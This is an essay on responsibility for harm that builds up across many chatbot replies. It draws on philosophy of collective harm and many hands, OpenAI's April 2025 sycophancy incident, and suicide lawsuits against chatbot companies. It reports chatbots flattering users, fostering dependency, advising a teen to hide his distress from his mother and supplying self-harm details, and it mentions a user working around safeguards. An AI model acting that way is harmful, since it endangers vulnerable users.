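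This objection matters less for a chatbot company than for a crowd, because Marta's replies all came from one company's chatbot. With a thousand torturers, somebody has to explain what ties each one to the rest. A closer comparison is the Bad Old Days, when one torturer turned one victim's switch a thousand times. Parfit can explain why that was wrong by pointing to the total effect of the torturer's actions, and nobody would accept the excuse that he only turned the switch one notch at a time.

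The comparison is still unfair to the company in two ways. The torturer knows what a thousand notches will do, but the company may have no idea where Marta is heading. Most of the replies also probably did Marta a little good, whereas none of the notches helps the torturer's victim.

### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a case in which every step brings a benefit. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may stay where he is or go up one setting and receive $10,000. He can never go back down. Every week he has a clear reason to advance, since he will be paid and won't feel the change. But if he keeps going, he will end up in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money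 to return to 0.

Quinn thought that most of us are like this man in some way. One more bite of food is a pleasure and changes nobody's figure, but very many bites do. Similarly, one more message at three in the morning comforts Marta and takes perhaps two minutes from her sleep, so it is hard to say at which message she should have put the phone down. Unlike Quinn's man, she can still phone her sister. But she is worse off in not knowing where more messages will lead, since he can try out different settings on the dial at the start of each week before he decides.

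On the standard theory of rational choice, the man's preferences are irrational because they run in a circle. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) think this diagnosis misses something, because wanting money and not wanting agony are ordinary preferences. They suggest that the man has two vague projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. A vague project needs many small actions, but no particular one of them. Someone writing a book can always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but she will never finish it if she always chooses the article.

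Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that for projects like these, the requirements of reason apply to the whole stretch of time. The writer has to work often enough. At any given moment she may work even if she would rather read, but she doesn't have to. So a pattern of actions can be irrational even though no single action in it is. They call this "top-down irrationality". The self-torturer must stop before the pain ruins his life, and any acceptable setting will do. They contrast this with the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that the self-torturer should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. If he planned to stop at 25 but stopped at 26, which is also bearable and pays more, it is hard to see what he did wrong.

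Their account also explains why the same step can be fine on its own but part of a disaster in a series. They imagine Barry, who has mild back pain and is offered $100,000, just once, to take an injection that will make the pain unnoticeably worse. He should take the money. Similarly, a chatbot that tells a stranger once that boundaries are healthy has given reasonable advice, even if giving Marta the same kind of answer for seven weeks was a mistake.

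Luke Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that the puzzle may only be a version of the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain of sand seems to turn something into a heap, but enough grains do. Everybody has to solve that paradox anyway, so the puzzle would give no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Stephen White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the vague-projects answer and the plan-based answer incomplete.

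For someone like Marta, the account has a more practical weakness. If there is no particular night on which she has to stop, she can tell herself every night that she doesn't have to stop yet, and be right each time. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that people stop in time without any special method, as when someone browsing the web gets back to an urgent memo. But a lonely person awake at three in the morning may not stop in time.

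### Does some step have to make a difference?

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), denies that every step can be harmless. He argues as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. If the torture victim were asked at each setting whether he is in pain, he would say no at 0. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would have to keep saying no all the way to 1,000. But at 1,000 he is in agony and would say yes, so at least one setting must feel different from the one before. The difference might be as slight as reporting mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten, and he could easily miss it when comparing the two settings directly.

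If nobody knows which step makes the difference, each one carries some expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. In Kagan's example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. A shopper who buys one chicken will probably change nothing. But she has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, and 1/25 × 25 = 1, so on average her purchase costs one chicken's suffering. (Strictly, she makes a difference only if the day's total sales are an exact multiple of 25, but the odds are the same.)

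The same calculation works for a conversation. Suppose ten replies each do a user 4 units of good, but one of them, and nobody knows which, tips her into a crisis that does her 100 units of harm. Each reply then has an expected harm of 1/10 × 100 = 10 units, which outweighs its 4 units of good. The whole conversation also does more harm than good, 100 units against 40. If Kagan is right, the replies in such a case only looked permissible.

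The reasoning holds even when the effect of each reply depends on the ones before it. Let V(k) be how well off the user would be if the conversation stopped after k replies. Then:

V(n) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(n) − V(n−1)]

If the conversation as a whole left her worse off, the left side is negative, so at least one bracket on the right must be negative too. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a similar point in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), about a version of the torturers case in which each torturer gains a clear benefit from his turn. If the benefit outweighs the added pain each time, the whole series is worth it, and if it doesn't, the turns weren't worth it either.

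In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Nefsky had used vagueness to challenge Kagan's argument. Between the settings that clearly hurt and those that clearly don't, there may be a stretch where neither answer is clearly right. The victim has to change his answer somewhere in that stretch, but where he does so may depend on how he happens to use the word "pain", without any change in how he feels. In the equation, V(k) may then have no exact value at some steps, so no single bracket has to be negative. Kagan's answer to this kind of worry is that the victim is spontaneously reporting how he feels, so a different report indicates a different feeling.

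In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Mattias Gunnemyr agrees that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument, but not that she refuted his conclusion. He argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in all such cases, even if nobody can say where it is. Chappell argues in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that the number of thresholds hardly matters, because the expected harm is much the same whether many steps each do a little harm or a few do a lot. So Kagan's conclusion looks safer than his argument for it.

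The odds are a bigger problem for Kagan. Mark Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) also criticizes the expected-harm reply. As Chappell explains in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Budolfson points out that supply chains contain buffers, so a shopper may have good reason to think she is much further from the threshold than average. If her chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens is 1 in 1,000, her purchase causes an expected 0.025 of a chicken's suffering. Kagan accepts the principle, agreeing that if she somehow knew that exactly 66 other chickens would sell that day, buying the 67th would do no harm.

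People have buffers too, such as a sister who phones or a job that gets them out of bed. If the crisis in the ten-reply example could come only at one of the last two replies, the first eight would have been harmless had the conversation stopped there, and the last two would carry 50 units of expected harm each. The expected harm of a reply therefore depends on what came before it, which a turn-level check leaves out.

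Whichever side of this dispute is right, the company can't show that it did nothing wrong by pointing out that every reply passed a turn-level check. If Kagan is right and the conversation did more harm than good, at least one reply was a mistake given everything before it, and the check missed it because it ignored the history. If Tenenbaum and Raffman's idea extends from rationality to right and wrong, the pattern may have been wrong even if every reply was acceptable.

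### Judging the reply or judging the policy

Perhaps, then, we should judge the company's policy, meaning whatever determines how its chatbot replies across all conversations. That includes the training, rules, memory and checks, as well as any decision to leave something unchecked. None of these philosophers makes this proposal about chatbots, but much of the argument for it, and some of the argument against it, can be drawn from their examples.

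One example is a self-torturer with amnesia, whom Tenenbaum and Raffman invented for a different purpose. He forgets each step after taking it, believes an accident caused his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. He ends up in agony, but he seems to have chosen reasonably every time. A turn-level check uses about as little information as he has. The company has much more, because it knows that people come back night after night. The man is excused because he couldn't help forgetting, but the company doesn't have that excuse, since it chose to test replies one at a time.

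Parfit imagines a nuclear reactor with many components, each of which has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. An engineer who ignored such small chances when designing the reactor would be making a terrible mistake. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, the world would run the risk 100,000 times a day and could expect a catastrophe about every ten days. A company whose chatbot sends millions of replies a day is in the engineer's position, although the stakes in each case are far lower.

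Looking at the policy also lets the company compare it with alternatives, which matters even when the average reply and the policy as a whole both seem good. Suppose that a million users each get the ten replies from the earlier example, but only one user in 1,000 is heading for the crisis. The average reply then does 4 units of good and 0.01 units of expected harm, and the whole policy does 40 million units of good and 100,000 of harm. Now suppose the chatbot asked now and then about the other people in a user's life, and that this mildly annoyed everyone but prevented half the crises. If the annoyance came to 0.02 units of harm per user, the change would add 20,000 units of harm and prevent 50,000. The company ought to make it, even though the average gain is only 0.03 units per user.

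A consequentialist can use Kagan's method to judge a chatbot's policy directly by its results, because choosing the policy is itself an act, or a handful of acts, with large results. This doesn't require the rule-based reasoning that Kagan rejects. He refuses to condemn an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it, or by appealing to the best general rules, because the act itself may have had no bad results. For a single company, judging the policy also avoids Nefsky's question about what makes an act part of the set.

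But a policy affects users only through replies, so the company can fairly ask which reply its critics would change. If keeping users well is a vague project, there may be no answer. Marta's chatbot should have asked about her sister at some point, though not specifically in week four. Staff can't apply a rule like that message by message, but they could measure how often the chatbot asks about other people over many long conversations and set a target. Most organizations handle such duties this way.

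It is also unclear whether to judge the policy in the example by its effect on all users or on a narrower group. Averaged over everyone, it does far more good than harm, but among people who have written at three in the morning for weeks, it might do more harm than good. A company will want to use the broad average, while an injured user will point to the narrower group. The fairest test is probably whether the company could have told those users apart with reasonable effort. If it could easily have recognized them and replied differently, it chose to treat them like everyone else. If it could not, the broad average is the right one to use. The verdict therefore depends on how well the company can monitor users and how much monitoring they should have to put up with.

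Judging policies can also let companies off too easily. Even the best available policy will hurt some people, and telling one of them that the policy works well overall isn't much of an answer. Nobody should need statistics to recognize that some replies are wrong whatever policy produced them, such as one that encourages a user to attempt suicide.

Marta also played a part, since she sent half the messages and how she balances solitude and company is up to her. We don't usually blame a baker because a customer always wants one more slice. But a baker doesn't answer each customer's doubts about the next slice, whereas the chatbot told Marta that cutting back on people was healthy. Quinn's puzzle is about whether the man with the device is rational, not about the person who keeps paying him. If that person knew where turning the dial would lead, or could easily have found out, we would hardly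 excuse them just because each offer was generous on its own.

On balance, when harmless-looking replies are said to have added up to harm, it is better to judge the policy behind them, because the company chose it and could have changed it. The law has its own ways of treating a series of acts as one wrong, which don't always match this reasoning. Calling the policy the company's choice also hides the people who made it. Hundreds of people may each have shaped a small part of it, and any of them could say, like one of Parfit's torturers, that the result would have been the same without them.

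## Who is responsible when many people each had a small part?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for its results. People usually blame either the person at the top or the whole organization, and Thompson thought both habits distort the idea of responsibility.

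Blaming the leader of an organization often lets people escape the consequences of their mistakes. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" but suffers few consequences, and the search for whoever made the mistakes ends early. Blaming the organization makes it easier to compensate the victims, and Thompson does not object to fining organizations. But blaming only the organization treats an engineer who warned against a release the same as the manager who ignored her.

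Thompson prefers to start with individuals, whom he holds responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he argues that these ordinary standards work better inside organizations than people assume, provided we don't accept excuses too easily. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in an office, but accepting it as an excuse would excuse everybody. Ignorance is a better excuse, though not for someone who ought to have known. An oil executive who should have known that crews with strong incentives to finish fast may cut corners is not excused because he didn't foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure.

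It also helps to specify the outcome for which someone might be responsible. Perhaps no individual is responsible for all the damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but someone may well be responsible for failing to take the usual precautions at the well. Likewise, no employee made Marta stop phoning her sister, but somebody may have decided to release a chatbot without testing what it does over seven weeks.

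Even so, Thompson admits that after we have blamed each person for what he or she did, the harm can still be much greater than all the individual faults put together. In a 2015 book, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem by this gap. They say the problem arises when we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of the individuals responsible. Thompson's definition, unlike theirs, includes cases where a good investigation might find the culprits.

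*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* distinguishes five kinds of responsibility, each with its own version of the problem of many hands, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who has to explain, nobody who has to pay, nobody whose job it was to prevent the harm, or nobody who would take that job on unasked. The book expresses the hope that people can agree on a fair division of responsibilities if they help design the procedure for dividing them. The reviewer asks why people who disagree about what fairness is should agree on a fair division.

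### Why computers make it harder

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. The others were "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the list for machine learning.

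Machine learning adds more people to the process. One group chooses the data, another trains the model, another selects the best version and another monitors it in use. A company may also start from a model that someone else trained, which was the work of many people.

Nissenbaum complained that programmers treated bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody had to answer. That excuse sounds more plausible in machine learning, because every statistical model makes some errors. Suppose a system for detecting skin cancer is right 94% of the time, as its makers promised. They can attribute every missed tumor to the expected 6%, although people decided that a 6% error rate was acceptable. A chatbot company that reports 95% reliability in difficult long conversations could excuse the remaining failures in the same way.

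Nissenbaum compares blaming the computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet is part of the cause, but it intended nothing. California law now bars the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Nissenbaum used "ownership without liability" to describe how software companies insist on their property rights while disclaiming responsibility for what their products do, usually in terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add that a newer way to avoid liability is to blame the user for misusing a system whose proper use was never clear, and they give accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

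### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of one bad update shows what happens in practice when many people each have a small part. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people. It also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day.

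According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often builds such updates by testing many small training adjustments separately and then combining them into one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

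For example, using invented numbers, suppose the main signal takes 10 points off a flattering reply, and three teams each make a change that adds 4 points back. Tested alone, each change still leaves flattery with a penalty of 6 points, so the model avoids it. Together, the changes add back 12 points, which leaves flattery with a reward of 2 points.

In this example every team made a difference, because removing any one change would restore a penalty. But if a fourth team had added another 4 points, the total would be 16, and removing any one change would still leave 12. Each team could then truthfully say that the result would have been the same without it. Thompson handles such cases by asking whether an act would have been necessary if no other sufficient cause had been present. If we extend that test to combinations of changes, all four teams count as causes, since each change would be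 decisive if one of the others were missing. Being a cause doesn't make a team blameworthy, though. A team that carefully tested its own change, and had no way of testing it with the others, has a good excuse.

The combined model then went through several checks before launch.

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
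| Safety evaluations that could block a launch | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | OpenAI reports no warning |
| A/B test | A small number of users, who tried the new model | They seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some felt its behavior was slightly off |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk for some time, and that researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The update had good results, but a few experienced testers were uneasy about it. The company released it and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

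The decision was easier to defend in April than it is now, because the testers' unease was vague and none of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy. But the people who made the decision had both the good numbers and the testers' doubts, which the people who built a single change may not have had. Whoever designed the review process could also have noticed that nobody was testing for a fault that OpenAI's own Model Spec explicitly discouraged. Both groups could have seen these problems without reading any users' conversations.

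Many of the flattering replies broke that rule in the Spec, so the episode is an imperfect example of cumulative conversational harm. The acceptable steps here were OpenAI's internal decisions. OpenAI's accounts acknowledge risks to mental health but do not report that the update injured anyone. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published on April 29, OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up usually rates one reply, so training on it has the same weakness as a turn-level check.

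Both accounts use "we" throughout and name nobody. Thompson criticizes the official report on the attacks of September 11, 2001, for falling back on sentences such as "information was not shared", from which a reformer can't learn whose job to change. "We decided to launch" is only slightly better. There is a reasonable case for leaving names out of a public statement, since staff may admit mistakes more freely if they don't expect to be named in the news. But somebody inside the company needs to know who decided what.

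### Is there sometimes nobody to blame?

People at OpenAI could have stopped the April update, but Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with machines that learn, there may be nobody who could have predicted or prevented what happened. He says a person is responsible for a machine only if they have control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. An operating manual normally passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for the results unless the machine behaves differently, in which case the manufacturer is.

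A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save battery power, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it to. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control to assume responsibility.

This only partly describes a chatbot. Its developer can't predict exactly what it will write to Marta in the fifth week. But the model's parameters stay the same while she talks to it, the developer can test it before release, and OpenAI withdrew the April version within days. Matthias grants in a footnote that the manufacturer of an elevator that learns might still be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse with time. Since August 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged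 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, it has been able to foresee this kind of failure, though not which user it would harm, and Thompson expects no more foresight than that from an executive.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias identified only one gap of several. They distinguish four:

- A *culpability gap* means that nobody deserves blame, as when many people contribute to a car crash that none of them could have predicted.
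- A *moral accountability gap* means that people can't explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient how an AI system reached a diagnosis.
- A *public accountability gap* means that citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency.
- An *active responsibility gap* opens before any harm occurs, when people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or aren't able or motivated to do it.

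Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of the last is a manager who sincerely believes that her company's products make life more comfortable, and that preventing any bad effects on people's well-being is not her job. The April episode looks most like this gap. OpenAI had people studying emotional reliance, but apparently nobody whose job was to stop a sycophantic model from reaching the public. A company can have this gap without any learning machines, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the same point about responsibility gaps in general.

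Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarizes Daniel Tigard's argument. Either we can trace what a machine did to a person, who is then responsible, or we can't, in which case nobody is a fitting target for blame and it was a mistake to demand one. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2018) also argue that our everyday ideas of accountability are robust enough to cope with new technology. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) lists several more philosophers who challenge or deny such gaps.

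Tigard is right that not every misfortune has a culprit, but tracing responsibility is a matter of degree. We might trace Marta's withdrawal to forty employees and find that each bears only a little responsibility, the situation that worried Thompson. Even if nobody deserves blame, somebody may still owe Marta money or an explanation.

Simpson and Müller (2016) accept the gap but deny that it is a problem. They argue that we should tolerate some failures in AI if the risk is as low as technology allows, just as we accept that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI. There is no settled standard, for example, for how a company's chatbot should treat someone who writes to it every night at three in the morning.

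*Diffused responsibility*, a paper on AI systems that advise doctors, argues that gaps in responsibility can happen but are not inevitable, and that they arise when organizations manage shared responsibility badly. This seems to be the best description of what happened in April 2025, since OpenAI could have given someone the job of testing for sycophancy.

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are worth having. Some choices are tragic because every option leaves a real moral claim unmet, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. Such choices weigh on the people who make them. Letting a machine decide can spare people some of that burden, but only if we don't then insist on finding a human to hold responsible. He limits this claim to some cases and some machines.

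Chatbot companies face conflicts like this, such as whether a chatbot should ask lonely users about their families. But the company settles much of how the chatbot handles them when it trains it, so it hasn't really handed the decision to a machine. A doctor in an emergency has to work with what is available, but the company can make the choice less tragic by paying for better research and tests. Excusing the company would remove one of its reasons to pay for them.

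### Ways to assign responsibility anyway

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can be an agent in its own right, because it forms judgments and acts on them through procedures that don't depend on any one member. Suppose three managers would each support launching a product only if the tests are sound, users will benefit and the risks are acceptable, but each doubts a different one of these points. All three would vote against the launch, but if they vote on each point separately, every point passes by two to one and the company launches the product.

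Pettit calls it a "problem of no hands" when a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members are. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think the conclusion that no member is responsible is too hasty. In the example, each manager could at least have objected when the procedure gave a result that all three opposed.

Treating the company as the responsible agent suits the April case fairly well. OpenAI had a real choice, its staff collectively had the relevant information, and it could have stopped the release. Thompson doubts it matters much whether an organization is truly a moral agent, because we can fine or condemn it either way. He objects to blaming *only* the organization, since its members still have to carry out any reform.

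Danaher reports that List has also suggested that some AI systems might be responsible in the way that groups are. For now, Marta would be worse off if the chatbot were held responsible instead of the company. The company can compensate her and change how it works, but the chatbot owns nothing and can't decide to retrain itself.

Thompson proposes naming someone responsible in advance. After a failure, investigators should separate individual mistakes from flaws in the organization's structure. The organization should then appoint overseers to watch that structure and change it, or recommend changes. If the overseers neglect this task, it will be clear who is to blame for the next failure. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know a company best usually have friends there.

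*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* similarly argues that institutions may assign responsibility to individuals if they do so fairly. At a chatbot company, fairness would require giving the named person access to the test results and the power to delay a launch, because without that power she is only a scapegoat chosen in advance. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* also points out, about automated cars, that it is hard to choose one person when the work spans several organizations. The same problem arises when one company develops a model and another offers it to users.

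After the April episode, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behavior explicitly before each launch, and to let warning signs block a launch even when the numbers look good. It did not say who would give the approval. An officer named to give it might have launched the April update too, since she would have seen the same good results and vague doubts. But she would have had a reason to ask, well before April, why no test covered sycophancy.

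People can also owe an explanation without deserving blame. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an oversight committee or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. OpenAI's second account of the April update provided some of this accountability. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. However, OpenAI chose what to disclose, and no forum could make it answer further questions.

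A related weakness, according to *Find the Gap* (2024), is that people inside organizations that build autonomous systems rarely have roles in which they must answer to those the systems may harm. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that those who design or use such systems take on responsibility for the gaps. For Marta, that would have to include answering questions about her own conversations, as well as publishing a general account of what went wrong. An explanation may change little if it costs the company nothing, which is one reason to combine it with a duty to pay. Cooper and colleagues favor strict liability here, so that whoever is best placed to prevent the harm bears the cost instead of the victim.

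Whichever of these remedies is used, the fairest way to divide blame is by what each person knew and could control. By OpenAI's account, the largest share would go to the people who made the launch decision and to those who knew about the risk of sycophancy and could have added a test for it. Testers who reported their unease would deserve little or none. Someone who had improved the memory feature, with no reason to suspect a problem, would deserve none.

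These shares need not add up to 100%, since each of the two gunmen in Parfit's example can be fully to blame for the same death. Thompson similarly argues in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation. Courts do have to divide damages, but how much each person pays is a separate question from how much each is to blame.

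### What share does the user bear?

Marta also had some knowledge and control, and in the early weeks she could easily have phoned her sister instead. But the company can study millions of conversations and learn where some of them lead, while she has seen only her own. If the company thinks she should have known better, it should be able to point to something it told her that would have helped.

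Some users deliberately work around safeguards, like the person in the chat logs who used a pasted message to preserve the chatbot's personality. This is a better reason to assign a user some responsibility than the number of hours they spent chatting, though this person may not have understood what the safeguards were for.

Being careless with one's own welfare also differs from being careless with other people's. Marta was perhaps imprudent to lose so much sleep, but she mainly hurt herself. The company made choices for millions of people and had a business interest in their use of the product. Her imprudence may weaken her complaint, but it doesn't make the company's choices more careful.

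Age affects knowledge and control. A twelve-year-old may understand that a chatbot is a program but have little idea how a habit can grow over months, and she will find it harder than an adult to stop. Her parents may bear some responsibility, but only as far as they knew or could have known about the conversations, which are easy to miss when she has them on a phone in her bedroom. The company may have clues that her parents lack, and if she asks for help with seventh-grade homework every afternoon, it can infer that she is probably a child.

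Illness can remove the ability a user needs to protect herself. Someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to recognize that a belief is false, so it is unfair to say she should have checked it. But illness rarely takes away every ability. A person with depression can usually decide whom to see and whether to use a chatbot, and it would be insulting to treat her as incapable. A user's responsibility depends on whether her illness affected the particular judgment that went wrong, such as whether to trust a chatbot that kept agreeing with her.

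Dependence is a harder case because it develops partly through the user's own choices. We hold a drunk driver responsible even though he could no longer drive safely when he crashed, because he chose to drink and knew what alcohol does. People who become dependent on a chatbot also chose more freely before they became dependent. But a lonely woman who starts chatting with one during her first week in a new city has much less reason to expect trouble than a man who orders a sixth drink before driving home. As these risks become better known, adults who ignore them will bear more responsibility than Marta does. Companies will also bear more responsibility, since they can learn about the risks sooner and from far more conversations.

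## What do the lawsuits against chatbot companies allege, and where do they stand?

The problem of many hands arises when an injured family decides whom to sue. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and ten employees and ten investors whose names they did not yet know. They allege that the employees helped cut short the safety tests of GPT-4o and that the investors pressed for an early launch.

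Dozens of other people have sued over chatbots, and most of them sued OpenAI. A complaint is one side's account, written to persuade, and so is the defendant's answer. Many complaints also quote individual replies that would break any provider's rules, so we could not always learn much about someone like Marta from a win for the family.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of talking to a character on Character.AI. She sued the company, its two founders and Google.

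According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the chatbot allegedly used sexually suggestive language with the boy and asked if "he had a plan" for suicide. Sexually suggestive language with a child would break most providers' rules. The question about suicide is harder to judge without knowing how the chatbot handled the answer, because a crisis counselor would ask it too. By Garcia's account, the boy's last exchange with the chatbot was about coming home to it, and it urged him to come. A reviewer who saw only that exchange might object to romantic role-play with a child, but would probably not realize that the boy's life was in danger.

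Other allegations concern the pattern of replies. Garcia and other families argue that the company designed its chatbots to be addictive, and three families of girls aged 12 to 14 also argue that the design fosters emotional dependency.

Character.AI argued, among other things, that the suit would restrict speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, which means only that they could succeed if the facts she alleged were true. She settled with the defendants in January 2026, so no jury decided whether those facts were true. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

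### How Adam Raine's use changed

The Raines' case has the most detailed public account of how a user's conversations changed over time. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their law firm, Edelson PC, quotes Adam's chats with ChatGPT from September 2024 until his death on April 11, 2025. The last column below is a judgment about the replies in each group, with every reply considered on its own.

| Period | What Adam brought to ChatGPT | What it allegedly did | Would one reply break the rules? |
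|---|---|---|---|
| September and October 2024 | Chemistry, Spanish, college plans, driving rules | Answered, praised his curiosity and offered to continue | No |
| Late fall 2024 | Loneliness, two recent losses, a sense that life had no meaning | Explained emotional numbness, named some philosophies and asked open questions | No |
| December 2024 | The thought that suicide was possible calmed him | Told him that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch" | Arguable |
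| January 2025 onward | Questions about methods | Gave detailed information, sometimes with crisis resources | Yes |
| March and April 2025 | Reports of four attempts | Advised him not to open up to his mother, and offered to help with a letter to his parents | Yes |

For the first three months or so, this could be Marta's case. The Raines complain that when Adam first described feeling nothing, ChatGPT "gently asked if he wanted to explore his feelings more" and didn't suggest a mental health professional. Many kind adults would have done the same. The December reply is more troubling because it made a suicidal thought sound normal and, in the part the Raines quote, didn't point him to anyone who could help. But it was sympathetic and probably true. From January on, the Raines allege replies that no provider would defend, so they no longer need to argue that acceptable replies added up to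 harm.

The Raines also allege that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that in March he averaged 3.7 hours a day, often past two in the morning. OpenAI's moderation system, which scores each message for signs of trouble, allegedly flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The Raines say that flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, but that the system never stopped a conversation.

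A turn-level check could have let many of those messages pass, since about half scored 50% or lower. A session-level check might also have missed the trend, depending on what it measured. Flagged messages and total use both grew roughly tenfold, which suggests that about one chat in a hundred produced a flag at both the start and the end of the period. The share of worrying messages would therefore have changed little, but a count would have shown that the boy went from raising the subject every few days to raising it several times a day.

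The Raines allege that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations, and that doing so would have revealed isolation, suicide attempts and farewells. They add that the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk, although months of conversation made its meaning plain. If these scores come from a later run of the same tool over his saved messages, rather than from the time of the chats, they show what OpenAI could have detected but not what its systems detected at the time.

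The Raines also allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single prompts before releasing it. They infer this from OpenAI's published report on GPT-5, a later model, in which GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The inference is plausible, though the newer, multi-turn tests may also have been harder in ways other than length.

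### The rules and OpenAI's answer

The Raines also object to OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT. They allege that until May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. OpenAI then allegedly told it to give users room to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to take extra care instead.

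If this is right, ChatGPT broke the rules when it gave Adam practical help but followed them when it kept him talking. The second point matters more for cumulative harm because the policy applied to everybody. Such a policy is reasonable, since a flat refusal can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. The Raines say Adam's use rose sharply after the February change. But he was also getting worse, and a published rule affects replies only once the company trains or instructs a model to follow it.

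OpenAI first expressed sympathy and told Fortune (2025) that it was reviewing the filing. In its formal answer on November 25, 2025, the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. The Raines' own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

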